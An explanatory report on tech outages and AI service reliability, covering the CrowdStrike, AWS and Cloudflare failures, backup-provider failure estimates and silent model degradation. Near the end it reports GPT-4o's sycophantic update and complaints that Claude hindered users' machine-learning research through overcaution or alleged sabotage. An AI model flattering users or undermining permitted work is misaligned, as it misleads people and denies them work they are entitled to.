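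Delta Air Lines later published its own figures, which Koenig (2024) reported in *Delta's Q3 profit fell below $1 billion after global tech outage*: 7,000 cancelled flights, $380 million in lost revenue and $170 million in extra costs, less $50 million saved on fuel. The net loss of $500 million is well over half of the $860 million that Parametrix had estimated for all the Fortune 500 airlines together. Parametrix may have set the airline figure too low, since it published when Delta's week of cancellations was barely over. Delta also recovered much more slowly than its rivals from the same update. CNN traced Delta's cancellations to its crew-tracking software, and an airline that has lost track of its crews can't fly even once its other computers are working.

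Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the Fortune 500's losses from the CrowdStrike outage. CyberCube, which also models insurance risk, estimated insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion across the whole cyber insurance market, according to CIO Dive. Some claims have gone to court. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that one insurer argues it owes United Airlines nothing because others have already compensated the airline in full.

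### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

AWS divides its cloud into regions, and the most popular is Northern Virginia, according to InfoQ (2025). Its services there include DynamoDB, a database that AWS rents to customers and uses to run many of its other services. To connect to DynamoDB, a program looks up the database's address in DNS, the internet's directory.

DynamoDB runs on so many machines that AWS uses software to keep the directory up to date. One program writes plans listing the machines that should receive traffic, and a second program applies those plans. AWS runs three independent copies of the second program in separate groups of data centres, so that the work continues if one fails.

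AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to a program that updates DynamoDB's entry in the directory. Just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October, one of the program's three copies was running unusually slowly. It had checked before starting that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, a second copy had installed a much newer plan. The slow copy overwrote that plan with its old one. The second copy, which was clearing out old plans, then deleted the old plan that had just come into force. The deletion left DynamoDB's directory entry blank and the system in a state that none of the three copies could repair.

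This fault could not have happened if AWS had run only one copy, because it needed two working at once. But running a single copy would have been riskier in other ways.

Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and had DynamoDB working again by 2:40 a.m., but most of the outage was still to come. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, keeps a short-term "lease" on each physical machine and uses DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. EC2 fell behind on these renewals while DynamoDB was down, and the leases expired. Virtual servers that were already running kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on machines without a lease.

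When DynamoDB returned, EC2 tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many that renewals timed out before they finished and went back into the queue, a condition AWS calls "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established procedure for this. Just after 4 a.m. they limited the incoming work and began restarting the machines that managed the leases, which cleared the queues. New servers could then start, but a second backlog left many of them without a network connection. Automatic health checks treated the missing connections as equipment failures and took working capacity out of service, until engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m.

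Recovery took until the following afternoon, and some customers' data warehouses were unavailable until early on 21 October. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reported that the messaging service Signal was down for hours, as were some of Amazon's own video and music services. Amazon Connect, which other companies use to run call centres, also failed, and some callers heard a busy tone or silence. A bank that planned to send customers to its contact centre if its AI assistant failed could have lost both.

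AWS gave no figure for its customers' losses, and estimates of the losses from CrowdStrike's update are a poor substitute. Parametrix noted in 2024 that healthcare companies, which the update hit hard, were less exposed in its analyses of outages at the large cloud companies.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, passing traffic along and filtering out attacks. One of its tools uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor is a person or a bot. The model relies on a file of "features", the traits it bases this estimate on. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every few minutes and sends it to every machine on its network to respond quickly to new bots.

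On 18 November 2025 its engineers changed the permissions on a database to improve security and reliability. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the request for building the feature file did not specify which database to read. Before the change this made no difference, because the request could see only one relevant set of entries. Now it returned duplicates as well. The file normally held about 60 features, and the software on each machine had a limit of 200. The new file exceeded the limit, and the software crashed. (Cloudflare describes the file as doubling in size, which would give only about 120 features, and does not explain the difference.)

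The limit was itself a safeguard against the software using too much memory, and it left plenty of room for ordinary growth. Cloudflare had no check on the file before it went out. The company has since promised to treat configuration files from its own systems as cautiously as files from customers.

Finding the cause took more than two hours, partly because the network kept recovering. Engineers were changing the database one part at a time, so each new feature file could be good or bad depending on which part had handled the request. Staff suspected an attack, and this seemed more likely because Cloudflare's public status page happened to fail too, even though it runs on another company's equipment. At 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first errors, engineers replaced the file with an earlier version and most traffic returned.

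The failure also affected services with no obvious connection to bots. Cloudflare Access, which companies use to control staff access, rejected most new login attempts, so some employees could not open their employers' applications. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for customers to ask afterwards, such as whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved services, and whether anyone planned to undo those changes. Cloudflare did not estimate what the outage cost its customers.

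### The mechanisms the three cases share

In all three cases, engineers removed the original fault within about three hours, but recovery took longer.

| Failure | Time to remove the first fault | Wider recovery | Main cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | 78 minutes | Up to 10 days | Someone had to repair each computer by hand |
| AWS | 2 hours 52 minutes | About 14½ hours, longer for some data warehouses | Backlogs in other AWS systems |
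| Cloudflare | About 3 hours | About 5½ hours | Restarts and a rush of logins |

An institution that plans only for the time a supplier needs to fix a fault will therefore plan for too short an interruption.

Two of the failures spread because an automated change went everywhere at once. The usual remedy is a staged rollout, in which a change goes to a small group first and moves on only if nothing breaks. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 per cent of the computers that eventually crashed, 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases for content updates and given customers more control over when they receive them. The drawback is that customers in the later groups wait longer for protection. Cloudflare's case also shows that every step needs staging. It was introducing the database change gradually, but the file the database produced still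 went to the whole network within minutes.

Reliance on one region or control system is harder to spot. During the AWS failure, some customers in otherwise healthy regions around the world could not query their data warehouses because a defect made the software look up user groups in Virginia. Customers who had copied their DynamoDB tables to other regions could still use them there, though the copies were slow to exchange updates with Virginia. The region's history should have been a warning. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that an outage there four years earlier had also begun with DNS errors, and AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier DynamoDB failure that disrupted other services.

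A cloud's control system starts, stops and rearranges servers. It can fail while servers that are already running stay healthy, as it did in Virginia. A hospital that keeps a backup server running would have been much better off that morning than one that planned to start a backup only when needed.

Recovery tools can also depend on the thing that has failed. Cloudflare's customers change their settings through an online dashboard, but its login page used another Cloudflare product that was down, so most customers who were not already logged in could not log in. AWS had to repair some of its own internal tools before it could continue the recovery. Its support site switched to another region as designed, but then locked out legitimate customers because a connected system returned incorrect responses, and the designers had planned only for it to return none. An institution can run into the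 same trouble if its only copy of the emergency instructions is on the network that has gone down.

The fourth mechanism is a surge of retries. Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and comes back from an outage with 60,000 waiting. A new request then waits a minute. If users' software gives up after 30 seconds and tries again, the new attempts join the back of the queue while the service works through requests that have already been abandoned, so it can run at full speed and still help almost nobody. Cloudflare's dashboard slowed down again for this reason after the main repair, when a backlog of logins and retries overwhelmed it. Engineers usually have to turn some requests away until the queue clears, which can look to customers like a second outage.

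### Older outages and newer data

Gunawi and colleagues (2016), in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, used news stories and companies' own reports to study 597 outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015. Many had no public explanation. Among those that did, upgrades, network failures and software bugs were the most common causes, at roughly 15 per cent each. They concluded that services with plenty of spare equipment still went down because a spare helps only if the system notices the failure, switches over correctly and the spare itself works. AWS's three copies of the same program are a similar case from ten years later.

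Newer data cover the frequency of outages better than their causes. Parametrix monitors about 6,000 technology companies, and on an ordinary working day in July 2024 around 300 of them reported an interruption. On the day of the CrowdStrike failure 700 did, fewer than the more than 1,000 that had during some earlier cloud outages. The CrowdStrike day stood out more for severity, with companies rating 39 per cent of interruptions as critical, compared with about 18 per cent normally. Software companies fared fairly well because many run their cloud servers on Linux, which the faulty update did not affect.

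### The outages of 11 to 17 November 2026

Hundreds of interruptions occur on a normal day, so several will sometimes hit famous organisations in the same week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes such a week.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email, Teams and other workplace tools | A hidden defect in a network fix |
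| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights across the United States, for more than four hours | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments and transfers | A software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Flight departures | A system outage |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Website and app logins | A technical issue |
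| 17 November | National Security Agency | A classified internal network | Scheduled maintenance |

The flight stoppage was the longest nationwide one in 25 years. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. A cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system came to light the following week, but it was a separate incident. Microsoft also said that AI had not caused its outage. Outsiders can't do much to check the explanations, since several are only a few words long. Still, the causes the organisations gave are much like those in Gunawi and colleagues' study, with updates and maintenance prominent among them.

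AI may still have played an indirect part in at least one case. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and authorities urged organisations to install fixes quickly. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after this patching, and that this had happened at the National Security Agency. The agency mentioned only routine maintenance. In the week of the outages, a security company announced that AI had helped it find a flaw in Java, another widely used language, which led to another round of urgent updates.

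Google reported that attackers were using AI to study security patches and work out what weaknesses they fixed, which makes staged rollouts harder to defend. An organisation that waits a week to test a public patch may be exposed during that week, but installing the patch immediately may cause an outage. Waiting also may not reveal a defect. Microsoft had begun deploying the faulty fix over the summer, but the defect caused its global outage only in November.

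### What carries over to AI services

AI services run on clouds and networks of this kind, so they can fail even when the model works. dbaplus Community's *Why Did Cloudflare’s Global Outage Happen on Nov 18 2025?* listed ChatGPT among the services that went down with Cloudflare. ThousandEyes, which monitors internet traffic, noted that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, less than three weeks later. A hospital that depends on an AI model should count these failures as well as the model provider's own.

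AI providers can also make sudden changes, replacing a model for all their customers on the same day, much as CrowdStrike sent out its content updates. An institution can ask for the kind of control that CrowdStrike's customers now have, including notice of a change, the right to delay it, and time to try the new version on its own cases first. Retries could do more harm with AI, because a long request may occupy an expensive processor for minutes and software agents can repeat failed requests faster than people would.

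In other ways, AI outages should be easier to deal with. Most institutions reach a model over the internet, so a failure at the provider leaves their own computers intact. Staff don't have to restart thousands of machines in safe mode by hand, and service can return as soon as the provider recovers. A model also seldom holds the only copy of an institution's records, so sending requests to another model during an outage is usually simpler than moving a database, though the second model's answers may differ.

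The cloud cases are least helpful for understanding AI failures that produce no error message. CrowdStrike's crash was obvious. The nearest case to a silent failure involved an older version of Cloudflare's traffic-routing software, which some customers still used. It kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that used the scores to block bots treated real people as bots. Cloudflare could fix this by restoring the last good file because it knew when the trouble had started. If a hospital's model gradually begins to give worse advice, the hospital may not know which version was the last good one.

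## Estimating AI outages and testing whether backups fail together

A hospital choosing a backup for its AI tools needs to estimate how often each service fails, for how long, and how often both will be down at once. Public records of AI outages now go back nearly two years. They support a rough estimate for a single service but are much less useful for estimating joint failures.

### What companies report

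*AIDA* (Wu, 2026) introduced the AI Incident and Disruption Archive, a registry of outages at 30 providers from January 2025 to October 2026, to study how outages affect people who write trading software. Wu collected 8,189 reports from companies' status feeds and post-mortems, archived web pages, services that track status pages, and news and forum posts.

One outage can produce many reports. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot opened 35 hourly tickets for a single failure of its Kimi service. Wu merged reports that were close in time and concerned the same component, using a rule called complete linkage. Under this rule, a report joins a group only if it is close enough to every report already there, which stops a string of separate incidents from merging into one long incident. Merging left 5,868 incidents. Where sources disagreed, Wu gave priority to official status pages.

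Seventeen of the providers train and serve their own models, and they account for 3,085 incidents. Wu then kept only disruptions that lasted between 60 minutes and 24 hours and affected developers, for example through a coding tool or an API (the connection other software uses to call a model). This left 709 disruptions, totalling 2,586.5 hours.

| Company | Incidents | Disruptions of 1 to 24 hours | Hours | Mean length | Share of the period |
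|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 727 | 303 | 838.2 | 2.8 hours | 5.2% |
| OpenAI | 650 | 175 | 887.0 | 5.1 hours | 5.5% |
| xAI | 196 | 61 | 234.4 | 3.8 hours | 1.5% |
| Google | 97 | 37 | 217.7 | 5.9 hours | 1.4% |
| All 17 | 3,085 | 709 | 2,586.5 | 3.6 hours | – |

The last two columns are calculated from Wu's counts. The shares are slightly too high if some of a company's disruptions overlapped. About 14 per cent of the time, at least one of the 17 companies was having a disruption.

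The incident counts partly reflect how readily a company opens a ticket. MiniMax, another Chinese company, had 412 incidents, but only 5 met Wu's criteria for a longer disruption. Google had 97 incidents, of which 37 met the criteria.

Vendors' status reports omit the cause 95 per cent of the time. Among the longer disruptions with a stated cause, 27 per cent came from an upstream cloud supplier, 20 per cent from a change to software or settings, 19 per cent from overload, 15 per cent from bugs and 14 per cent from network routing. If only 5 per cent of the 709 disruptions have a stated cause, these shares are based on about 35 events.

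AI providers know more about their outages than they publish. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 high-severity incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. Reviewers who labelled the incidents separately agreed closely. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services. A large customer could reasonably ask its provider for a similar breakdown.

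### What users report

Ookla runs Downdetector, a site where people report problems with online services. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises Ookla's analysis of 3.72 million American reports from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. Ookla counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot together had 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 and ChatGPT for 2.

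Some of Claude's increase probably comes from how Ookla set the threshold. Claude had almost no reports for about the first 195 of the 471 days, until mid-July 2025, which pulled its median down. By March 2026 it averaged 2,830 reports a day, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. If its median was below 283, an average day that month counted as a high-signal day. Claude may well have become less reliable as it grew, but more users would produce more reports even if it hadn't.

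By contrast, ChatGPT receives so many reports on an ordinary day that only a very large failure multiplies them by ten. It had only two high-signal days in early 2026, yet it accounts for four of the five highest daily report counts for AI services in the record, including one of roughly 68,000.

Downdetector also shares suppliers with the services it tracks. IsDown's *Downdetector.com, API and Explorer* (2025) records about 22 hours of degraded service at Downdetector during the Cloudflare failure of November 2025, when many people had outages to report.

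Ookla's data show when many people noticed a problem, while AIDA shows when a company acknowledged one. A hospital whose software calls a model through an API should start with AIDA. If its staff mostly use a chat app, Ookla's figures are closer to their experience.

### Hours of disruption and hours of loss

Anthropic and OpenAI each reported disruptions about 5 per cent of the time, but their customers did not lose 5 per cent of their service. For example, OpenAI (2026) put the disruption of 23 July 2026 at 6 hours 42 minutes in total and said that "some users" saw errors or delays. A network maintenance failure at a supplier had disrupted traffic to one region of OpenAI's systems, and the supplier's automatic defences against attack then caused a second wave of disruption.

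If one request in ten failed during those hours, a customer lost the equivalent of about 40 minutes of service. But the loss depends on the kind of work. An AI agent that needs 20 successful requests in a row would finish only 12 per cent of its tasks at that failure rate, unless it could retry failed steps.

A short disruption can also be complete. OpenAI (2026) reported that a routing change on 14 July overloaded part of its capacity for about 40 minutes. Affected users could not load ChatGPT on the web or sign in. The incident was too short to be included in Wu's 709 incidents.

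An institution can best correct the provider's reported outage time by using its own log of failed and late requests. A hospital that has used a service for six months can compare that log with the provider's incident record and work out how much of each reported hour it lost.

### From the record to an estimate

The simplest estimate of yearly disruption time multiplies the number of disruptions per year by their mean length. Anthropic's 303 disruptions in 666 days come to about 166 a year, or roughly 460 hours at 2.8 hours each. OpenAI had about 96 a year, totaling 490 hours. The totals are similar, but a clinic that can work from paper for four hours would probably cope better with many short disruptions than with fewer long ones. It should separately count the disruptions that exceed its impact tolerance.

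Means are also misleading when a few incidents are very long. IsDown counted 20 Anthropic incidents in December 2025. They typically lasted 30 to 60 minutes, but the mean was 553 minutes. If 18 of them had lasted 45 minutes each, the other two would have accounted for 171 of the month's 184.5 hours of incidents. In January, IsDown counted 24 incidents but fewer than half as many hours. One month's figures are a poor basis for a contract or a staffing plan.

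Wu's limit of 24 hours removes the longest events, so AIDA's averages can't show how bad the worst case might be. Suppose a hospital's AI provider has two disruptions a year that last longer than a day. If disruptions that pass the first day end at a steady rate, after one more day on average, one will last at least ten days about once in 4,000 years. If their lengths instead follow a power law, in which a disruption ten times as long is about 32 times as rare, one will last that long about once in 16 years. Two years of data contain too few long disruptions to show which pattern is right.

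If an event has never happened, the upper limit on its yearly rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is roughly three divided by the years of observation. With 22 months of records, an outage longer than any yet seen could still happen up to 1.6 times a year. Pooling records from several providers lowers the limit, but only if the providers are alike.

It is safer to plan for such an outage as a separate scenario than to include it in the average. Ten days is a reasonable length to try, since some organisations took about that long to recover from CrowdStrike's faulty update. The hospital can ask what it would do on the second day and on the eighth without first agreeing on how likely the outage is.

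### How often two services fail together

If two services are each down 5 per cent of the time and their failures are unrelated, both will be down 0.25 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.05), or about 22 hours a year. Engineers who assess nuclear plants learned not to trust this calculation for spare pumps and generators, because one flood or bad repair can disable both a machine and its spare.

Their simplest correction is the beta-factor model. It divides a component's failures into those with a cause of their own and those with a shared cause, and β is the fraction with a shared cause. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains that the model assumes every component in the group fails when the shared cause occurs.

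Let p be the fraction of time that each service is down. Shared causes take both services down for βp of the time. Each service is also down for (1 − β)p of the time for its own reasons, and those periods coincide by chance for ((1 − β)p)² of the time. Both services are therefore down for about:

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.05 and an illustrative β of 0.1, the first part is 0.5 per cent and the second is 0.2 per cent. The total of 0.7 per cent is nearly three times the figure for unrelated failures.

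| β | Both services down | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 22 |
| 0.01 | 0.30% | 26 |
| 0.1 | 0.70% | 62 |
| 0.3 | 1.62% | 142 |

Shared causes matter even more when services are reliable. Suppose only a tenth of the reported hours are a real loss, so that p is 0.005. Unrelated failures would then coincide for 13 minutes a year. With β still at 0.1, both services would be down at the same time for about four and a half hours a year, nearly all of it from shared causes. Reducing the failures specific to each service would barely change that total.

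### Estimating the shared fraction

Nuclear regulators estimate how often components fail together by counting past failure events. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), about 1 per cent of failure events in pairs of motor-driven pumps disabled both pumps. Each such event counts as two pump failures, so β, the share of pump failures that were shared, is about 2 per cent. Among failures caused by the pumps' surroundings, such as heat or debris, the share that disabled both pumps was more than three times as high.

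An analyst could do something similar with AIDA's start and end times for Anthropic and OpenAI. The analyst would first estimate how many overlaps chance would produce. Multiplying the two companies' disruption counts by the sum of their mean lengths, then dividing by the hours in the record, gives 303 × 175 × 7.9 ÷ 15,984, or about 26 overlapping pairs. If the analyst found 46 pairs, 20 would need another explanation. Attributing all 20 to shared causes would account for 40 of the companies' 478 disruptions, making β about 8 per cent. Repeating the calculation with hours instead of counts would be better still, because p measures time.

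Chance overlaps may be more common than this suggests. If both companies have more trouble on busy weekday mornings, their disruptions will coincide more often even without a shared fault. Wu's study of trading software compares each disruption with the same hours on nearby days, and doing that here would improve the estimate of chance overlaps.

A bigger problem is that most disruptions have no cause given, so the analyst can't tell which 20 pairs were the unusual ones, or whether a common supplier, overload or the time of day explains them. The hospital could still measure how long the two services had been down together, but it couldn't tell whether a different backup would do better, and answering that question is the main reason to estimate β.

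The stated causes do not settle the matter either. If every upstream cloud failure hit both companies, β would be at least 27 per cent, but the July network failure affected only one region of one supplier. Companies may also be more willing to explain an outage when someone else was at fault, which would inflate the share attributed to the cloud.

Longer records may help less than one would hope. American nuclear plants recorded 25 complete common-cause failures from 1997 to 2001 and only two from 2017 to 2020. The decline is good for safety, but Ma and colleagues expect it to make future estimates harder.

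They also advise against using a general factor for a dependency that analysts already know about. If one digital control system runs several pumps, the model should include that system's failure as a separate event. Likewise, if an institution's two AI providers use the same cloud region, its estimate should list that region separately, with its own failure rate. β then covers only the shared causes that are missing from the map.

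### Overload from a rival's failure

Two services with no supplier in common can still fail together if one goes down and its users switch to the other. Suppose the larger service handles 50 million requests an hour, and the smaller handles 20 million with room for 5 million more. If the larger one fails, a tenth of its traffic is enough to fill the smaller one.

In the clearest reported case, from June 2024, the search service Perplexity went over capacity because of a surge in requests while ChatGPT was down, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). Claude failed the same morning, but its website showed a different kind of error. IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam* reported that a ChatGPT outage of more than ten hours led to a surge in searches for alternatives, but it describes no rival failing as a result.

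A sudden rush of users can overload a provider even when no rival has an outage. Claude went down under "unprecedented demand" after some users left ChatGPT in protest at an OpenAI defence agreement, Tom's Guide reported in *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'*. On another occasion, new sign-ups overwhelmed one of OpenAI's databases even though the company had extensively load-tested the systems involved.

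The mechanism is best documented inside a single company. OpenAI explained that a cloud supplier took one copy of a ChatGPT database offline for routine maintenance. Traffic moved to the remaining copies, and unexpected retries from OpenAI's own systems added to the load until requests began to fail.

Overload is still only a guess at the cause of the failures of 3 September 2026. It has probably caused other failures, but these cases are too few to estimate how often.

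An analyst can still estimate how much it would matter if an outage at one service overloaded the other. If this happened during 2 per cent of each service's downtime, both would be down for another 0.2 per cent of the time, or about 18 hours a year. Choosing a backup on a different cloud would not reduce those hours.

### Whether the backup can take the load

A provider may reject traffic from a hospital's backup account even while its service is working normally. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, customers may get errors if their usage rises sharply, so they should increase it gradually, which a hospital will not do if it switches all its work at once. Anthropic also gives some new or little-used accounts lower limits, which increase automatically as the account builds a history. According to *I’m encountering 429 errors*, customers can request higher limits once they use at least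 half of their current ones. A hospital that leaves its backup account idle until an emergency will not qualify, but it can also negotiate custom limits with Anthropic's sales team.

The usual answer is to send the backup a small share of everyday work, perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. This builds a usage history and reveals expired passwords early. The backup's workload will still jump ten or twenty times when the main service fails, so the hospital should agree in advance on a limit that covers the full load, and test it.

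Software that switches to a backup provider can make an outage worse. *ContinuityBench* (2026) tested a system that moved conversations from one provider to another, with 100 requests switching at the same time. They immediately exceeded the backup's rate limit, which on a free plan might be 15 requests a minute. The system retried every refused request after exactly two seconds, so the retries kept arriving together and the limit never had time to reset. The remedy was to add a random delay to each retry.

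Many institutions switch between AI providers through a gateway, a program that sits between their software and the providers. In the tests that led to *FailureAtlas* (2026), two gateway failures went undetected by every standard monitoring tool. A gateway is also a new single point of failure, so a test should include losing the gateway.

### Whether the backup does the same job

A backup that answers every request may still give worse answers than the main system. Many companies host the same open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compared those hosts on school mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Most performed about equally well, but some were worse at particular tasks. The researchers also repeated some of their measurements twice to check which host was the cheapest acceptable choice. That choice changed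 in 4 of 17 cases the first time and 2 of 18 the second, although prices had mostly stayed the same. In one case the quality of the previous choice had fallen below the minimum, so a backup that passes one test may not pass a later one.

The comparison used 150 questions for each of two subjects and 100 for the third, which is enough to find large differences. If a model gets 90 per cent of 150 cases right, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points takes roughly 860 cases. The hypothetical hospital's clinics hold 600 consultations a day, so two days of past consultations would be enough, though doctors would have to check the notes.

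*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts of the same model also differ in speed, availability, how software must communicate with them, and how much text they accept at once. A long patient record could exceed the backup's limit even if most records fit, so the test cases should include some of the longest.

Switching to a different model creates further problems. Institutions adjust their prompts, the standing instructions they give a model, until one model follows them reliably. Given the same prompts, another model may add a polite opening sentence to an answer that was supposed to contain only billing codes, and the billing software will reject it. Tools, such as a function that lets the model look up a patient's medicines, can also break because AI providers expect requests in different formats. Each backup model therefore needs its own tested prompts and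 tools, and when staff change those for one model, they must update those for the other.

### Switching off the main service

The only way to test all of this together is to turn the main service off. Ticong recommends temporarily removing the main model from a workflow and checking that employees can finish the same task without requesting new access, rebuilding their prompts or waiting for engineers.

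The hospital could start with one clinic on a quiet afternoon and later test all its clinics on a busy morning. The best method is to block the connection to the provider on the hospital's own network, which cuts off every program that calls the provider. Changing a setting in the gateway would test only the route the engineers know about. The test should last several hours, because some limits and queues cause trouble only after a while. A doctor should be able to end it immediately if patients are at risk.

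The most useful results are how long the first correct note takes to arrive through the backup, what share of notes arrive in time, and how many errors doctors find in the notes. Staff should then switch back while the clinics are still busy, since the backlog can overload the main service when it comes back.

When one hospital runs this test, the backup provider's other customers use it as usual. In a real outage, many of them may be switching to it at the same time, so the hospital should repeat the test with its backup limit cut in half and decide beforehand which clinics would get the notes that still come through.

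## When many institutions get the same wrong answer

Switching off a model tests whether an institution can cope without it, but not whether staff would notice if its answers got worse. An outage causes error messages and complaints within minutes, and someone starts the fallback. Bad answers usually look like good ones, so staff keep using them.

Suppose the benefits office decides 4,000 claims a week. Its model begins to misread a common kind of payslip, and the office wrongly rejects an extra 3 per cent of claims, or 120 a week. If nobody notices for eight weeks, 960 households will have lost their rent support, and somebody will have to reread 32,000 decisions to find them. A three-day outage might delay more claims, but the office would know which ones and could pay them late.

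The number of people harmed is roughly the extra error rate multiplied by the number of decisions made each week and the number of weeks before someone notices. The office can't do much about the error rate and doesn't want to make fewer decisions, so it should put most of its effort into noticing errors sooner. The harm also spreads if many institutions rely on the same model, or on models that make the same mistakes, because a person turned away by one institution may get the same wrong answer from the next.

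### Models that got worse without stopping

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began to complain about its answers. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public record of the incident, dates the first fault to 5 August. Anthropic opened the record only in early September.

Three separate bugs caused the problem. One sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for a version that could read much longer documents. Another damaged the text, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters. The third was in a compiler, the software that translates a model's calculations into instructions for a particular chip. This bug sometimes removed the most likely next word from the choices.

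McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary of Anthropic's post-mortem, reports that the first bug initially affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the bug much more common. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it affected 16 per cent of requests in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the same people got bad answers repeatedly. The peak was only 0.18 per cent for requests made through Amazon's cloud, so two hospitals using the same model that week could have been affected very differently.

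McAllister gives several reasons why Anthropic took so long to find the bugs. The company's tests did not pick up the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another.

OpenAI had a different kind of failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users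 who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The company began withdrawing it four days later.

An institution might well have missed this. If a doctor suggests a wrong diagnosis, a sycophantic model agrees with it, and the doctor is likely to rate the answer highly.

The main case from 2026 concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces two months of complaints to three changes. In March the company made the model reason less by default before answering, because long waits made the program seem frozen. Later that month, a change meant to discard old reasoning once, after an idle hour, instead discarded it at every step for the rest of the session. In April an instruction to keep answers short made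 the model worse at coding. InfoQ (2026) quoted a user who believed instructions to be brief led the model to skip rereading its source material.

| Case | Duration | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, misrouted requests | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | Users' complaints |
| GPT-4o, sycophancy | 24 to 29 April 2025 | Early use and internal signals |
| Claude Code, less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Users' complaints |
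| Claude Code, lost reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Users' complaints |
| Claude Code, short answers | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Wider tests during the investigation |

In each case the company had tested its system and found nothing serious enough to stop it. The table probably makes detection look easier than it is, since companies can only write about declines that somebody noticed.

Announcements don't reliably solve the problem either. Anthropic explained the lower reasoning setting in a message inside the product, but Fortune (2026) reported that many users complained the company had not highlighted it. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

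Customers may also be unable to tell a fault from a deliberate limit, because a bug, a limit and an over-cautious model can all produce the same poor answer. In November 2026, people using Claude for machine-learning research complained that it was working against them. In *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson denies that the company degrades answers about AI research when serving them, but acknowledges that it limited some research skills when training the Fable 5.2 model. *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026) adds that Anthropic blamed some of the reports on the model being too cautious, and that in June it had removed undisclosed research safeguards from an earlier model.

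### How an institution could notice

The simplest check is a fixed set of test cases with known answers, which the institution runs every day and after every announced change. The benefits office could use 500 old claims that experienced clerks have already decided, including some with unusual payslips.

The office should use the same cases each time it tests the model. Suppose the model's score falls from 90 to 87 per cent, or 15 more wrong answers out of 500. If the office had drawn a fresh set of claims for each run, luck alone would produce a difference that large about one time in eight. With the same claims, it can compare the answers one by one. If 25 went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, luck alone would produce a split that uneven less than one time in 50.

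The test also has to run under the same conditions as the real work. The faults in Claude Code did not affect Anthropic's API, so a customer who tested the model through the API would have found nothing wrong while its programmers struggled with Claude Code. The bug that discarded reasoning appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour. Anthropic's staff missed it partly because many of them used a different version of the program from the public.

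Testers need many separate sessions to detect a rare fault. When 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong server, a test of 150 cases has a 30 per cent chance of missing that server, even if each case opens a new session. If all 150 cases share one session and follow-up messages stay on the same server, the chance is about 99 per cent.

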